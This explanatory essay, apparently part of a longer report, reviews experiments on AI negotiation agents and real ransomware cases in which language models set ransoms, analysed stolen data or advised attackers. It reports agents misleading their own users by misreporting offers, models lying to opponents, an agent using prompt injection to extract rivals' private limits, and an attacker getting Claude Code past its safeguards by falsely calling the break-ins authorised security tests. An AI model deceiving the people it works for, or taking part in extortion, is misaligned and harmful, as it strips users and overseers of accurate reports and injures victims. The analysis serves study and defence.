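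The warm agent pays 75,000 more per deal but is still better for the firm, because it loses fewer deals. If the hard agent reached a deal in two out of three talks, the firm would do equally well with either. The gang gains far more than the firm does from switching to the warm agent.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win ruthlessly, and its opponents often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and use what it learned to get the best possible terms. It did well at reaching deals, securing a good share for itself and leaving a good impression.

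Another agent, Inject+Voss, used *prompt injection*, sending text that the opposing model treats as an instruction. It got opponents to reveal their private limits and claimed a great deal of value, but ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. This tactic has no real equivalent between people. If a firm let a model answer a gang directly and put the firm's reservation value in the prompt, the gang could use the same trick.

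### Why the results may not hold under threat

Even for ordinary business, the tournament shows only that warmth and good results were correlated. The researchers did not add warmth to prompts at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways, and the main analysis accounted only for warmth and dominance. The competition's overall ranking also rewarded agents for making a good impression, so some of the friendly agents' success came from the scoring rules.

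Negotiating a ransom is more like haggling over the price of a chair than negotiating a job offer. The gang and the firm can trade a few things, such as the timing of payment or proof that the key works, but they mostly argue about one number. Vaccaro and colleagues report the overall gain in points from warmth for scenarios with several issues, where sharing information can increase the total. A friendly agent has less to discover when the two sides are haggling over one price.

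Both agents in each negotiation also ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, which is now well out of date. OpenAI trained it to be helpful and polite, so it may reward politeness more than a criminal would. In a separate part of the study, Vaccaro and colleagues had people negotiate against the agents, and by an early count 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations. People's impressions correlated with the models' impressions at 0.54, so the models were a fair but imperfect guide to how people felt. Nobody in either part had threatened anyone.

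The threat in an extortion case could change the tournament's result in either direction. Ruthlessness failed in the tournament because opponents walked away. An agent that walks away from a chair loses only a few points, but a firm that walks away from a gang may lose its files, so it may put up with treatment that a chair buyer would not. Some targets, though, are angry enough to refuse a deal that would save them money, and friendliness from the people who caused the damage may not calm them.

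The finding about long conversations depends heavily on the setting. In the ransomware chats that Meurs and colleagues studied, the short conversations ended without payment, probably because victims who meant to refuse stopped writing. The tournament agents kept negotiating until they agreed or gave up, so a long exchange was a sign that they were far apart.

### Does AI miss the nuance?

Moty Cristal, who negotiates with ransomware gangs for the security firm Sygnia, doubts that a chatbot can handle attackers. He said that AI is typically "not sensitive enough to pick up on human emotion" and lacks the nuance needed to connect with attackers (Jackson, 2025, *Don't Respond to Ransomware Attackers With AI, Experts Say*). A badly worded reply could anger an attacker who still has access to the network and can encrypt or wipe more files.

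Cristal has experience that no laboratory study can match, but his firm sells the services of human negotiators. The article describes no case in which a chatbot's reply made an attacker retaliate. He was also speaking in March 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

A human negotiator also has fewer clues to emotion in a typed chat. Police rely heavily on a calm, soft voice and listen to how the other person sounds. A ransomware negotiator sees only text, often from someone following a routine. An angry message may be a real loss of temper or a standard way to hurry the victim, and neither a person nor a model can easily tell which.

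The bridge experiment is some evidence against Cristal's view. The researchers had programmed the negotiator's messages in advance, so no person was adapting them to each participant's feelings. Participants still reported rapport and trust, and more than half of those who received the usual sequence agreed to move to safety. Well-chosen words can apparently help build rapport and persuade people even when nobody is listening. But those participants were imagining a crisis, and the negotiator wanted to help them, whereas a gang has no reason to think that its victim's negotiator is on its side.

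Other evidence supports a narrower version of his objection. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models and found that people adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models opened at extreme positions regardless of how much bargaining power they had. A model might therefore make a badly judged offer in a courteous message, and an attacker who lost patience would be reacting to the amount offered.

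None of these experiments put a model in conversation with an angry person who could do real damage. Role-play could come closer, with trained actors playing the attackers without knowing whether a person or a model was writing the replies. Some actors would play attackers who are really losing their temper and others would play attackers who are faking it, since the right reply to one may be wrong for the other. Until such a test supports letting a model reply alone, Cristal's warning is a good reason for a person to read each message before it goes out, but a much weaker reason not to ask a model for a draft.

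## Skill and control: do people do better when a model negotiates for them?

A firm that asks a model for help negotiating wants good judgment about when to concede and by how much, as well as polite wording. Whether it gets that judgment depends on how the model compares with the person who would otherwise negotiate, and on how often that person overrules the model. Several experiments have measured one or the other, in games where nobody faced a threat.

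### GPT-5 against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on scenarios adapted from business-school negotiation courses. It also collected 167 sessions with students at the end of such a course. In 23 sessions, two students negotiated a job offer with each other. In the other 144, a student exchanged typed messages with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025.

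In 89 sessions, the student was selling a small property and GPT-5 was buying it. They could negotiate only the price, and the surplus was $200,000. All but seven sessions ended in a deal. The researchers then sampled 68 deals so that GPT-5 wrote the first message in half of them. In this sample, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average, or about $121,000, and the students took the rest.

In half of these deals, GPT-5 had a *scaffold*, software that made it summarise the offers so far and plan its next move before each message. Its share was 62% with the scaffold and 58% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

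In the remaining 55 sessions, students and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with seven terms. The students had just been coached on trading one term for another, and GPT-5 always had the scaffold. In a balanced sample of 40 deals, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%. If there were no real difference between them, a gap at least this large would occur 27% of the time (p = 0.27). So there is no good evidence that either side was better, though the sample was too small to detect a modest advantage.

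The property result is hard to interpret because GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no students bought the property from other students. If buyers tend to do well in this scenario, some of the 60.3% reflects the role rather than the model. A firm deciding whether to use a model would also want to know how the model and its own manager would each do against the same opponent, which this result doesn't show.

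If the figure did carry over to the worked example, where an equal split of 750,000 gives a ransom of 425,000, a gang with GPT-5's advantage would collect about 502,000, while a firm with that advantage would pay about 348,000. The difference of 77,000 either way is a lot of money, but the firm would save 250,000 if it had the backups that halve its cost of refusing. If both sides used equally good models, the advantage would presumably disappear.

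The 60.3% figure also covers only talks that ended in a deal. If 17% of talks failed, a side that got 60.3% of the surplus in the rest would average about half the surplus across all its talks. A side that could always get an equal split without the agent would therefore lose by using it if more than about 17% of its talks failed. In the property sale, 8% of talks failed.

### Why other tests make models look worse

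*LLM Rationalis?* reports much less favorable results for language models. It used a house sale in which the seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Pairs of people typically settled halfway, at $230,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both roles in 100 negotiations, and their median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. The model buyers typically opened at $225,000, the seller's minimum. As sellers, three of the four models often revealed that minimum early, against their instructions.

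The researchers then made one or both sides stronger or weaker, for example by telling the seller to get rid of the house in a recession. These changes should have moved the price but often did not. With full information about the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six versions.

The set-up may explain some of this. The prompts for these versions gave the buyer a target price of $225,000, so a buyer that opened there may have been following instructions. Each model also negotiated with a copy of itself, so at $225,000 the same model got the best possible result as buyer and the worst as seller. That price therefore does not show whether the model would have won or lost against a person.

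Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) also tested larger models in *The Illusion of Rationality* and had them play one another. The models showed distinct styles, although the researchers had expected that those with better general reasoning might settle on similar strategies. In a simple sale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller and badly as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to outperform its opponents in both roles, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both.

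When Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played copies of themselves, the first offer correlated with the final price at 0.78 and 0.91, respectively. Ríos and colleagues interpret this as *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first number mentioned. The correlation alone is weak evidence of a bias, because perfectly rational players in Rubinstein's game accept the first offer, which would give a correlation of 1. The sellers' opening prices are better evidence of careless reasoning, because they bunched at round numbers such as 50 even when the sellers' costs differed.

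These results are easier to reconcile with GPT-5's success given the models' different abilities. In *PieArena*'s scenarios with several issues, agents had to report what the final deal was worth to them. GPT-4.1 got this right 5.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%. Three of the four models in *LLM Rationalis?* were smaller versions of GPT-4.1 or the older GPT-4o, and an agent that cannot work out the value of a deal will struggle to adjust its offers to its position. But accurate arithmetic does not guarantee good results, since a version of o4-mini, the fourth model, calculated correctly 96% of the time in *PieArena* and still came last in those scenarios.

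The studies also measure different things. *LLM Rationalis?* mainly examines how offers change during a negotiation and whether they respond to bargaining power, while the 60.3% is a share of the money. An agent can open at an extreme price for no good reason and still do well, particularly if the first offer pulls the final price towards it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that more ambitious opening offers were associated with higher payouts, with a typical correlation of 0.39.

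*LLM Rationalis?* concludes that better models do not negotiate better, but it tested only four small models, which is not enough to establish that. Still, newer models do not always negotiate better. When the 13 models in *PieArena* haggled with one another over the price of a job, GPT-5 was clearly ahead of GPT-5.2, which came out four months later. Claude Opus 4.5 narrowly ranked first in the scenarios with several issues but eleventh at haggling. A firm that chose a model for a ransom negotiation based on its results in job-offer tests might therefore choose badly.

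GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models may well take more than 60% from a student, but the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is a reason not to assume that they do.

### Lying about the price

A model can also get better terms by lying. *PieArena* used GPT-5 to compare each agent's messages with its private instructions and count false factual claims, including those about the agent's own limit. In negotiations between models without the scaffold, the average number of lies per 100 messages was about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 for GPT-5.2, 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23 for GPT-5 and 11 for Grok 4.

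Some models lied much more often when they haggled over a single price. Sonnet 4.5 told 23 lies per 100 messages in the scenarios with several issues and 50 when only the price was open, while o4-mini's rate rose from 6 to 47. The researchers suggest that when only a price is at stake, most arguments rest on claims about costs, deadlines or rival offers that the other side cannot check.

Lying seems to have helped agents very little, at least in the scenarios with several issues. An agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent got about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus on average, and few agents lied nearly that much. The lie counts are also rough. GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.755 with those of two human annotators, but a panel of eight models agreed only weakly about what was a lie, so small differences in how often models lied mean little.

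In a ransom negotiation, a firm's model may not have the information to avoid claims that the stolen files contradict. The gang risks less by making false statements about its costs or its boss, because the firm already expects such statements to be false.

### Advisors, coaches and delegates

Most firms would want a person to approve what the model writes. The chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives some idea of what firms would lose by requiring this. Participants traded in groups of three. Each colour of chip was worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. Each participant played three games, one with each kind of help, in random order. Everyone in a group had access to the same kind of help and decided turn by turn whether to use it.

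The researchers measured each group's total gain as a percentage of the largest gain possible. Groups without AI had averaged 53.7% in an earlier experiment.

| Help available | Change in the group's gain | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 points | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 0.506 | 1.000 |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 0.033 | 0.100 |

The correction is necessary because making three comparisons increases the probability that at least one will look significant by chance. It roughly triples the smallest p-value. The delegate's effect is significant at the usual 0.05 level before the correction but not after it.

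The evidence that individuals gained is weaker still. Access to a delegate raised a player's own result by an estimated 2.8 points on the same scale, with a p-value of 0.067 before correction and 0.200 after. About a third of the players never let the delegate make a proposal. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to 4.3 points but leaves it about as uncertain.

The groups without AI came from a study of 216 people by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), so people were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. Zhu and colleagues checked that recruitment, pay and the game's interface were the same, but the two sets of people may have differed in other ways.

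Even so, participants preferred the advisor to the delegate by more than two to one, and many who chose the advisor valued being able to overrule it. The instructions did not mention that the model had outperformed people in simulations, so participants had little reason to trust it with the whole decision.

### What people did with the advice

Zhu and colleagues think people gave up much of the benefit of the model's advice. In games where players could ask the model for help, accepted proposals made with its help added an average of 3.2 points to the two traders' combined payoff, compared with 2.7 for those people wrote alone. But players asked for help with only 55% of their proposals. They changed 29% of the suggestions they received, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller.

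Coaching had even less influence. Only 30.5% of users changed their offer after reading the coach's comments. When deciding whether to accept another player's offer, users kept their first choice 96% of the time.

People tended to favour small, even swaps, which look fair but often miss possible gains. Zhu and colleagues point out that such offers can build trust between people who will deal with each other again. Building trust would be a poor reason to soften an offer in a short game with strangers, and perhaps also with a gang.

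Filtering does not fully explain the delegate's advantage. Accepted proposals that used AI were almost as valuable in advisor games as in delegate games (3.20 and 3.29) and almost as numerous (158 and 160). The larger difference was in the proposals people made by themselves, which were worth 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games.

Players who never used the delegate for a proposal averaged 21.8% of the possible gain, compared with 20.1% for players who did and 17.9% for individuals in the earlier study without AI. The delegates may have benefited everyone by offering better trades. But the evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after, and good traders may have chosen to play by hand. Zhu and colleagues note that people who ignored the advisor showed no similar gain, although the model had produced about as many good trades in those games. This makes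 it more likely that good traders choosing to play by hand explains at least part of the result.

Even if delegates do help the people they trade with, this would matter less in a ransom negotiation, where the two sides share an interest mainly in avoiding a breakdown. In the chip game a better proposal could make both traders richer, but when a firm's delegate gets the ransom down by 50,000, the gang loses 50,000.

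The players also had only 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than ten of them to respond, so advisor users had little time to consider its suggestion. A firm with a day to answer could check a proposed counteroffer carefully. Its staff may also know something the model does not, for instance that technicians have just recovered an important server. Overruling the advice for that reason would improve the result, though doing so out of panic might not.

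In the chip game, a delegate's mistake cost a player a small part of a bonus. If a firm's delegate agreed to pay a gang 700,000, the firm could still refuse, since nobody can enforce the deal. But the gang would have learned that the firm might accept such a price, and would find it hard to believe later claims that the firm could pay only 300,000.

### When the user stays in the conversation

Pan and colleagues studied a different kind of control, in which the agent negotiates but can consult its user. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, with GPT-5.6 Terra playing the user. Agents with a user could ask questions in a private chat and needed the user's consent before closing a deal. Agents without a user had the same preferences and limits in their prompts. In each negotiation, both sides ran on the same model.

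Agents' payouts were 13.7% higher on average when a user took part. The gain came from the information the user provided, since it vanished when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". When the user was consulted only before the talks, the gain was 7.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be chance.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the chip-trading experiment, where human involvement appeared to waste good proposals, because the two studies measured different gains. Zhu and colleagues counted what a whole group gained from trade, while Pan and colleagues counted what one side got for itself. Users made no clear difference in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where agents did best by finding trades that suited both sides. They helped most in a simple sale and in splitting a sum of money, which are closer to arguing about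 a ransom. These users were simulated and had exact preferences, so they were easier to consult than a tired manager would be.

Agents with a user also bargained more rigidly. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs, compared with 2.9% for agents without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Schelling described this kind of bluff, but here the user did not choose it. Such bluffs had almost no relation to the payout. In extortion talks, the other side may believe the bluff and leave, which could hurt the user.

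In 14.3% of negotiations, agents misled or improperly pressured their own users. Most often they misreported an offer or left out an important option. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misconduct towards the other side, such as inventing a deadline, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%.

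Agents gained nothing by misleading or pressuring their users, and much of this behaviour continued when the user was passive, occurring in 8.6% of negotiations. Another language model judged the behaviour, and these figures have no baseline because an agent without a user has nobody to mislead. But the behaviour is a danger for any firm whose directors read only an agent's summaries. If the agent wrongly reports that an extortion gang has made its final offer, the directors may approve a ransom that they could have reduced. Reading the gang's own messages before deciding is an easy way to catch this.

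### The person who writes the prompt

People influence a model that negotiates for them even if they only write its initial instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, asked participants to write prompts for agents that would buy or sell a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal produced a $4,000 surplus. All participants had the same goal, to get as much of the surplus as possible, and could test their prompts as often as they liked. In a separate task, people negotiated the same sale themselves.

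The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's, so the software did not even out the differences between good and bad negotiators. The content of the prompts explained 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the writers' gender and personality helped predict the results even though the agents had no information about who had written their prompts, and the pattern was sometimes the reverse of the one in human talks.

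Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". They found that switching to better models made little difference. Liang and Xu, who gave agents a common baseline prompt, found large differences between companies' models. These findings can both be true because each study varied something the other mostly kept fixed.

In extortion, access to the same model would not make the two sides equal. A gang that negotiates every week can compare results and revise its prompt, while most victims would write theirs once, during an emergency. Incident-response firms and insurers see many cases, so they could close some of that gap for their clients, as kidnap consultants already do for families.

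### From practice games to a ransom demand

Of all these experiments, the property sale is the most like a ransom negotiation, because both are mainly about one price. Some of what the best models do well, such as finding out which terms matter most to each side, is less useful in that kind of negotiation. It is more useful in negotiating a job offer, where it helps the two sides increase their combined gain. In *PieArena*, pairs of students negotiating a job offer achieved 87% of the largest possible combined gain, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%.

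Fear might make a model more valuable to a target. The students had taken a negotiation course and were playing for course credit, feedback and a chance to win $200. *PieArena* cites research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators. A manager whose factory has stopped may be untrained and desperate to end the talks, so he could lose more by bargaining alone than a student would. An experienced gang negotiator has less to gain from help, though a junior member who follows a script might gain a lot. None of the experiments tested managers in this position or gang members.

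The players also agreed to take part, and the organisers enforced the rules. In *PieArena*, a deal counted as soon as both sides confirmed the same terms. A firm that pays a ransom, by contrast, may get nothing for it, so an agent that bargains only over the price can leave the firm worse off. Suppose a working key is worth 800,000 to the firm, and the agent could get the ransom down to 350,000 without proof that the key works, or 425,000 with proof. If the proof raises the chance that the gang will keep its word from 60% to 90%, the firm's expected gain is 295,000 with proof and 130,000 without it.

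Most of the games assume that a deal is worth making, while most ransomware victims do not pay. *PieArena* used one scenario in which no deal was possible to decide which models to test. A buyer needed complete freedom to use a site, and the seller would sell only if its current use continued, whatever the price. Each model played both sides six times. Of 232 models, 83 failed at least once to end the talks without a deal. Only 20 of the other 149 then completed a job-offer negotiation correctly in all six attempts, so the 13 models in the final comparison are more reliable than most.

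The instructions in the site scenario stated plainly what each side could not accept. A firm's agent would have a harder task, because it would have to use incomplete reports about backups and recovery times to judge whether any ransom was worth paying.

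## What is known from real extortion cases in which a language model took part

In the experiments, researchers could read every message and knew what each side stood to gain. In real extortion cases, a model's provider can see what the criminal typed into the model, a response firm sees the messages its client received, and a journalist may see only what the gang chose to send. Few people outside the talks learn whether the victim paid.

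### The first reports, in 2025

In July 2025 the security company EclecticIQ described Global Group, a new gang that let other criminals use its ransomware in return for a share of the proceeds. The gang advertised a negotiation chatbot that it said would help partners who did not speak English. It was trying to attract recruits, so it had reason to exaggerate what the chatbot could do. Nobody has publicly linked a payment to the chatbot.

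The evidence for the next case is much better. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a user who may have extorted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services. The user worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and gave it a file of standing instructions that falsely described the break-ins as authorised security tests. The user relied on threats to publish stolen data and did not encrypt anything.

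Claude helped break into the networks, then read the victims' financial records, worked out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. It also drew up plans comparing extorting the organisation with other ways to make money from the data, such as selling it. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 according to one passage of the report, but occasionally exceeded $500,000 according to another.

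As the provider, Anthropic could examine how the user had worked with Claude, but it could see much less of what happened afterwards. Its report does not say whether any victim replied, bargained or paid, so it documents only the start of a negotiation, in which a model set the opening demands. Anthropic writes that Claude calculated "optimal ransom amounts", but nobody could know that a demand was optimal without knowing what the victim would have paid. The ransom notes printed in the report are simulations. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier to flag similar use.

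### Gangs that explain what they have stolen

FulcrumSec, a gang that steals data from cloud services without encrypting anything, appeared in the autumn of 2025. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) describes a negotiation in which the gang sent its victim a detailed explanation of how the stolen databases fitted together and how someone could use them to build a full profile of any customer.

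GuidePoint thinks a language model did this analysis, though it did not observe one being used and cannot say which model it was. It reasons that the analysis was more complex than the gang's known earlier work, and that the talks were too short for a person to have made sense of the databases without help. GuidePoint also found the messages clearer and more precise than those it usually gets from gangs whose members are not native English speakers. The clarity of the messages is weak evidence, because GuidePoint notes in the same report that FulcrumSec sometimes uses British spelling and may have English speakers among its members.

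The gang's own statements support GuidePoint's conclusion. After breaking into the technology company Avnet in October 2025, FulcrumSec sent a ready-made report on the theft to vx-underground, an X account that follows malware. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that the gang claimed to have used ChatGPT to summarise the stolen data and to have paid for it with an OpenAI key taken from the victim. The gang may have been boasting about the key, but there is little reason to doubt that it used a model of some kind.

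An analysis like this could raise or lower what a victim is willing to pay. Unlike a few sample files, a correct account of how the databases connect suggests that the gang has most of them and knows what they are worth. But a victim that learns exactly whose records were stolen can start warning those people, and then has less to gain from the gang's silence. GuidePoint believes the analysis gave FulcrumSec a firm position and little incentive to move from it. GuidePoint does not report the price, whether the gang lowered it, or whether the victim paid.

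FulcrumSec made its largest known demand, initially $25 million, to Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In June 2026 the gang told DataBreaches.net that it had taken 1.3 terabytes of the company's data, including details of five undisclosed drug programmes and some private AI models. It said a team of AI agents had examined those models, and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work.

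Uren makes clear that all of this is the gang's own account, and he does not say whether Novo Nordisk paid anything. Even if the estimate of three to five years is right, it is a poor guide to the most the company would pay. A rival drug maker would risk prosecution by using stolen research, so the data could in principle be worth years of work and still have few buyers. The amount Novo Nordisk should have been willing to pay depended on how likely it thought a sale to a rival was, and on whether it believed that paying would prevent one.

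The evidence about DragonForce, a larger and older gang, is weaker. The gang has claimed during negotiations and in advertisements to recruits that it has lawyers on staff, which implies that it understands the victim's legal exposure. GuidePoint Security considers the claim almost certainly false and says the "lawyer" is a language model. But a gang can claim to have a lawyer without using a language model, and GuidePoint publishes no message that only a model could plausibly have written. Uren writes that FulcrumSec and DragonForce both sometimes get paid, but does not link any payment to the use of AI.

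Other attackers have used models to document their victims' failings. In an attack described by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, AI agents left behind an 80-page audit of the victim's security. A person would need days to write one, so few gangs would have bothered before models could do it.

### Break-ins with no way to collect

Uren describes two lone hackers who used language models to break into networks but struggled to make money from their access. One used several models to breach nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. The other, in Ethiopia, breached at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks.

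The clearest failure is JADEPUFFER, which the cloud security company Sysdig disclosed on 1 July 2026. Sysdig called it an extortion operation run from end to end by a language model. The model broke in, stole passwords, encrypted files and left a ransom note. But it did not store the encryption keys or send them anywhere, so nobody could have unlocked the files. The note also asked for payment to a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation.

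The attacker had no key to hand over, so a victim who did not know this could have paid and still lost everything. The attacker would probably not have received the money either.

"End to end" also overstates what the model did, since CyberScoop reports that it did not carry out every step of the attack. *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adds that a person chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attack at every stage. If so, that person also failed to notice that the note contained somebody else's payment address. The case shows that a careless attacker with a capable model can do serious damage without making any money. It is weaker evidence that models have lasting limits, because an experienced criminal would have caught both mistakes in minutes.

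ZeroFox, another security company, thought at the time that autonomous agents would probably produce broken extortion demands. It expected the next such attack to come from an unknown group rather than one of the ten largest groups.

In August 2026 Raphael Satter of Reuters described logs in which a hacker from a gang called Aur0ra gave terse orders to an AI agent made by the software company Cursor, and the agent answered with technical advice. The victims included Bayou Title, an American title insurer. Aur0ra named the company on its leak site, which gangs usually do after failing to get a ransom. The model's contribution was to the hacking, so the failure is not evidence of how well it negotiates.

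### Prices based on the victim's own files

By the autumn of 2026, a gang called TITAN was advertising software built to set ransoms, according to *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. TITAN claims that the software sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, finds the most embarrassing ones, checks for signs of tax evasion, and then calculates the largest ransom the victim can certainly pay. TITAN also says that it runs the software on its own computers and can process up to 700 gigabytes in less than an hour.

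The newspaper got these claims from Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, which recommended two of its own products in the same article. The article doesn't indicate that anyone outside the gang has tested the tool or that any victim has paid a sum it calculated. Sorting files at that speed is plausible, since software for classifying documents is cheap and widely available. Estimating what a victim would pay is much harder. A rough estimate may not raise a gang's income, as in the earlier example of rich and poor targets, and TITAN gives no error rate.

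Leaked chats from a rival gang, The Gentlemen, are in one respect better evidence, because the members were not writing for an audience. They discussed using their own models to search stolen data for the files that would put the most pressure on a victim. As Самусенко describes them, the chats show only that the gang was considering this.

The most detailed account of a model advising during the talks comes from Israel. In November 2026, the Israeli television station Channel 12 reported on an attack that the security company Gambit Security had investigated. NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language article *Российский хакер поручил ИИ взломать сеть израильской компании* (2026) describes a single Russian hacker, while Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) describes a group. Both articles say that the attackers stole about half a million files from a large Israeli company and had an AI agent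 study its finances. The agent concluded that the company could afford about $500,000, and the attackers demanded that sum.

The company's representative replied that his manager would not approve anything close to the demand. He said experts had told the company that an attack like this usually cost between $60,000 and $80,000, and added that he was willing to negotiate. The attackers gave this reply to the agent, which interpreted it as a sign that the company was open to a deal. It advised them to keep negotiating and suggested a different way of presenting the payment.

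Judging by the details, the agent was closer to what Zhu and colleagues call an advisor, although the NEWSru.co.il headline says that the hacker had AI conduct the bargaining. The attackers brought the agent the company's reply and asked what to do. The agent needed little insight to interpret that reply, because the representative had said outright that he would negotiate. It was harder to tell whether $80,000 was near the company's real limit or a low opening offer, and neither article reports an answer from the agent.

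The estimate of $500,000 is also hard to judge. The agent estimated what the company could afford, which may be far more than it would pay to keep its files private. A gang with no AI might have reached the same figure. According to Intel 471's range for typical demands, $500,000 would be normal for a company with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. If the company was larger than that, as both articles' descriptions suggest, the agent's figure was low. NEWSru.co.il reports that the company's name has not been made public and that it is not known whether the attackers got any money. The two sides were still more than $400,000 apart when the known exchange ended.

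### Too busy to take the money

On 30 November 2026 Reuters published a survey of 16 firms that respond to cyberattacks, insure against them or make the technology involved. Most reported a sharp rise in break-ins during October, often of 30% to 100%. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli response firm Sygnia, said his company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had in the first half of the year. The full text appears in Claims Journal as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

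According to Segal, an American firm gave in to a ransomware gang's demands, but when it tried to pay, the gang answered, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

The story is a single anecdote, and Segal may have heard it second-hand, since Sygnia had not taken the case. If it is accurate, the gang had more victims than its staff could handle. A language model could have answered the firm within seconds, so perhaps the gang did not use one to negotiate, or did not trust one with the last steps, such as confirming a payment and handing over a key.

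The shortage of responders may matter more to victims than the gang's delay. Meurs and colleagues found that victims who used a response firm were more likely to get a discount. If AI helps criminals break into more companies than responders can serve, more victims will negotiate alone, and average payments could rise even if gangs don't use models for negotiating advice. The American firm fits that pattern, though it might have paid even with Sygnia's help.

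Some firms in the survey were less alarmed. Rapid7 counted 41% more incidents than in the previous October but no more severe ones, and Sophos and Huntress saw no increase. The figures cover break-ins and calls for help and do not show how many attackers used AI.

### Who saw the model, and who saw the money

| Case | What the model did | Evidence for the model's part | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
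| Global Group | Chatbot for talks | The gang's advertising | None |
| User extorting 17 organisations | Set demands, wrote notes | Misuse investigation by the provider, Anthropic | None |
| FulcrumSec | Analysed stolen data | Inference by GuidePoint Security, and the gang's own statements | Some victims paid, but no payment tied to AI |
| DragonForce | Possibly supplied legal claims | Inference by GuidePoint Security | Some victims paid, but no payment tied to AI |
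| JADEPUFFER | Ran most of the attack, wrote the note | Sysdig's analysis | None |
| TITAN | Sorts files, estimates ransoms | The gang's claims | None |
| Israeli company | Estimated a price, advised on a reply | Gambit Security's investigation, through the press | None |

It is impossible to tell from the last column whether a model has ever raised a ransom. Victims have strong reasons to keep payments secret, as do gangs that have promised silence, so victims may have paid even where no payment was reported.

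Even full payment records would not show whether the model's advice changed what victims paid, because none of these cases has a comparison group. If the Israeli company had eventually paid $200,000, the attackers might have got $150,000 or $300,000 without the agent's advice. One way to find out would be to compare many similar victims of the same gang, only some of whom faced a negotiator using a model. A gang might have such records, but outsiders don't. Even the gang would struggle to separate the model's effect from the effect of attacking richer companies if it started doing both in the same month.

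The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic caught its user because it watches for misuse, but a gang that runs a model on its own computers, as TITAN says it does, leaves no trace with any provider. GuidePoint noticed FulcrumSec because its messages were unusually elaborate. A gang that used a model only to judge when to lower its price would send short, ordinary messages that gave victims no reason for suspicion, so the most effective uses might be the hardest to detect.

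Most of the companies reporting these cases sell protection against them. GuidePoint Security follows its account of AI in negotiations with advice to leave the talks to trained professionals, a service it offers. Its observations may still be accurate, and on the whole its report describes AI as a source of only modest, gradual improvements. But a security company gains little from publishing a case in which a model gave a gang useless advice. Gangs have an even clearer reason to exaggerate, since a victim who believes a machine has already calculated the most it would pay may not try to bargain.

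### Is AI changing the business?

Lyne and MacColl argued in August 2026 that AI was improving the ransomware business without remaking it. In their view, criminals change their methods only when their profits fall. Ransomware took off in the late 2010s, when criminals began using mostly old software in new ways. They switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations that could afford large ransoms, tailored demands to each victim, divided the work among specialists, took payment in cryptocurrency and built brands that victims would trust enough to pay.

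According to the RUSI paper, finding more victims probably wouldn't help gangs much either, because they already have plenty. When Clop broke into more than a thousand organisations at once through a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, it apparently had trouble managing them all. The gang that was too busy to collect its ransom seems to have had the same problem.

GuidePoint Security's figures for one large gang, Akira, seem to contradict this, while those for another, Qilin, seem to support it. Akira received 78 payments worth over $42 million in the first half of 2025, when it was exploiting stolen credentials for a widely used network device. A year later, without a comparable campaign, it received 39 payments worth $8.7 million. GuidePoint concludes that access to victims determines how much a gang earns in the short term. Over the same period, Qilin doubled the number of victims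 it named, from 326 to 659, but the number of payments it received fell from 65 to 43. GuidePoint suggests that many of Qilin's attacks did too little damage to make victims pay. It seems that gangs can find plenty of networks to enter, but far fewer victims who need to pay.

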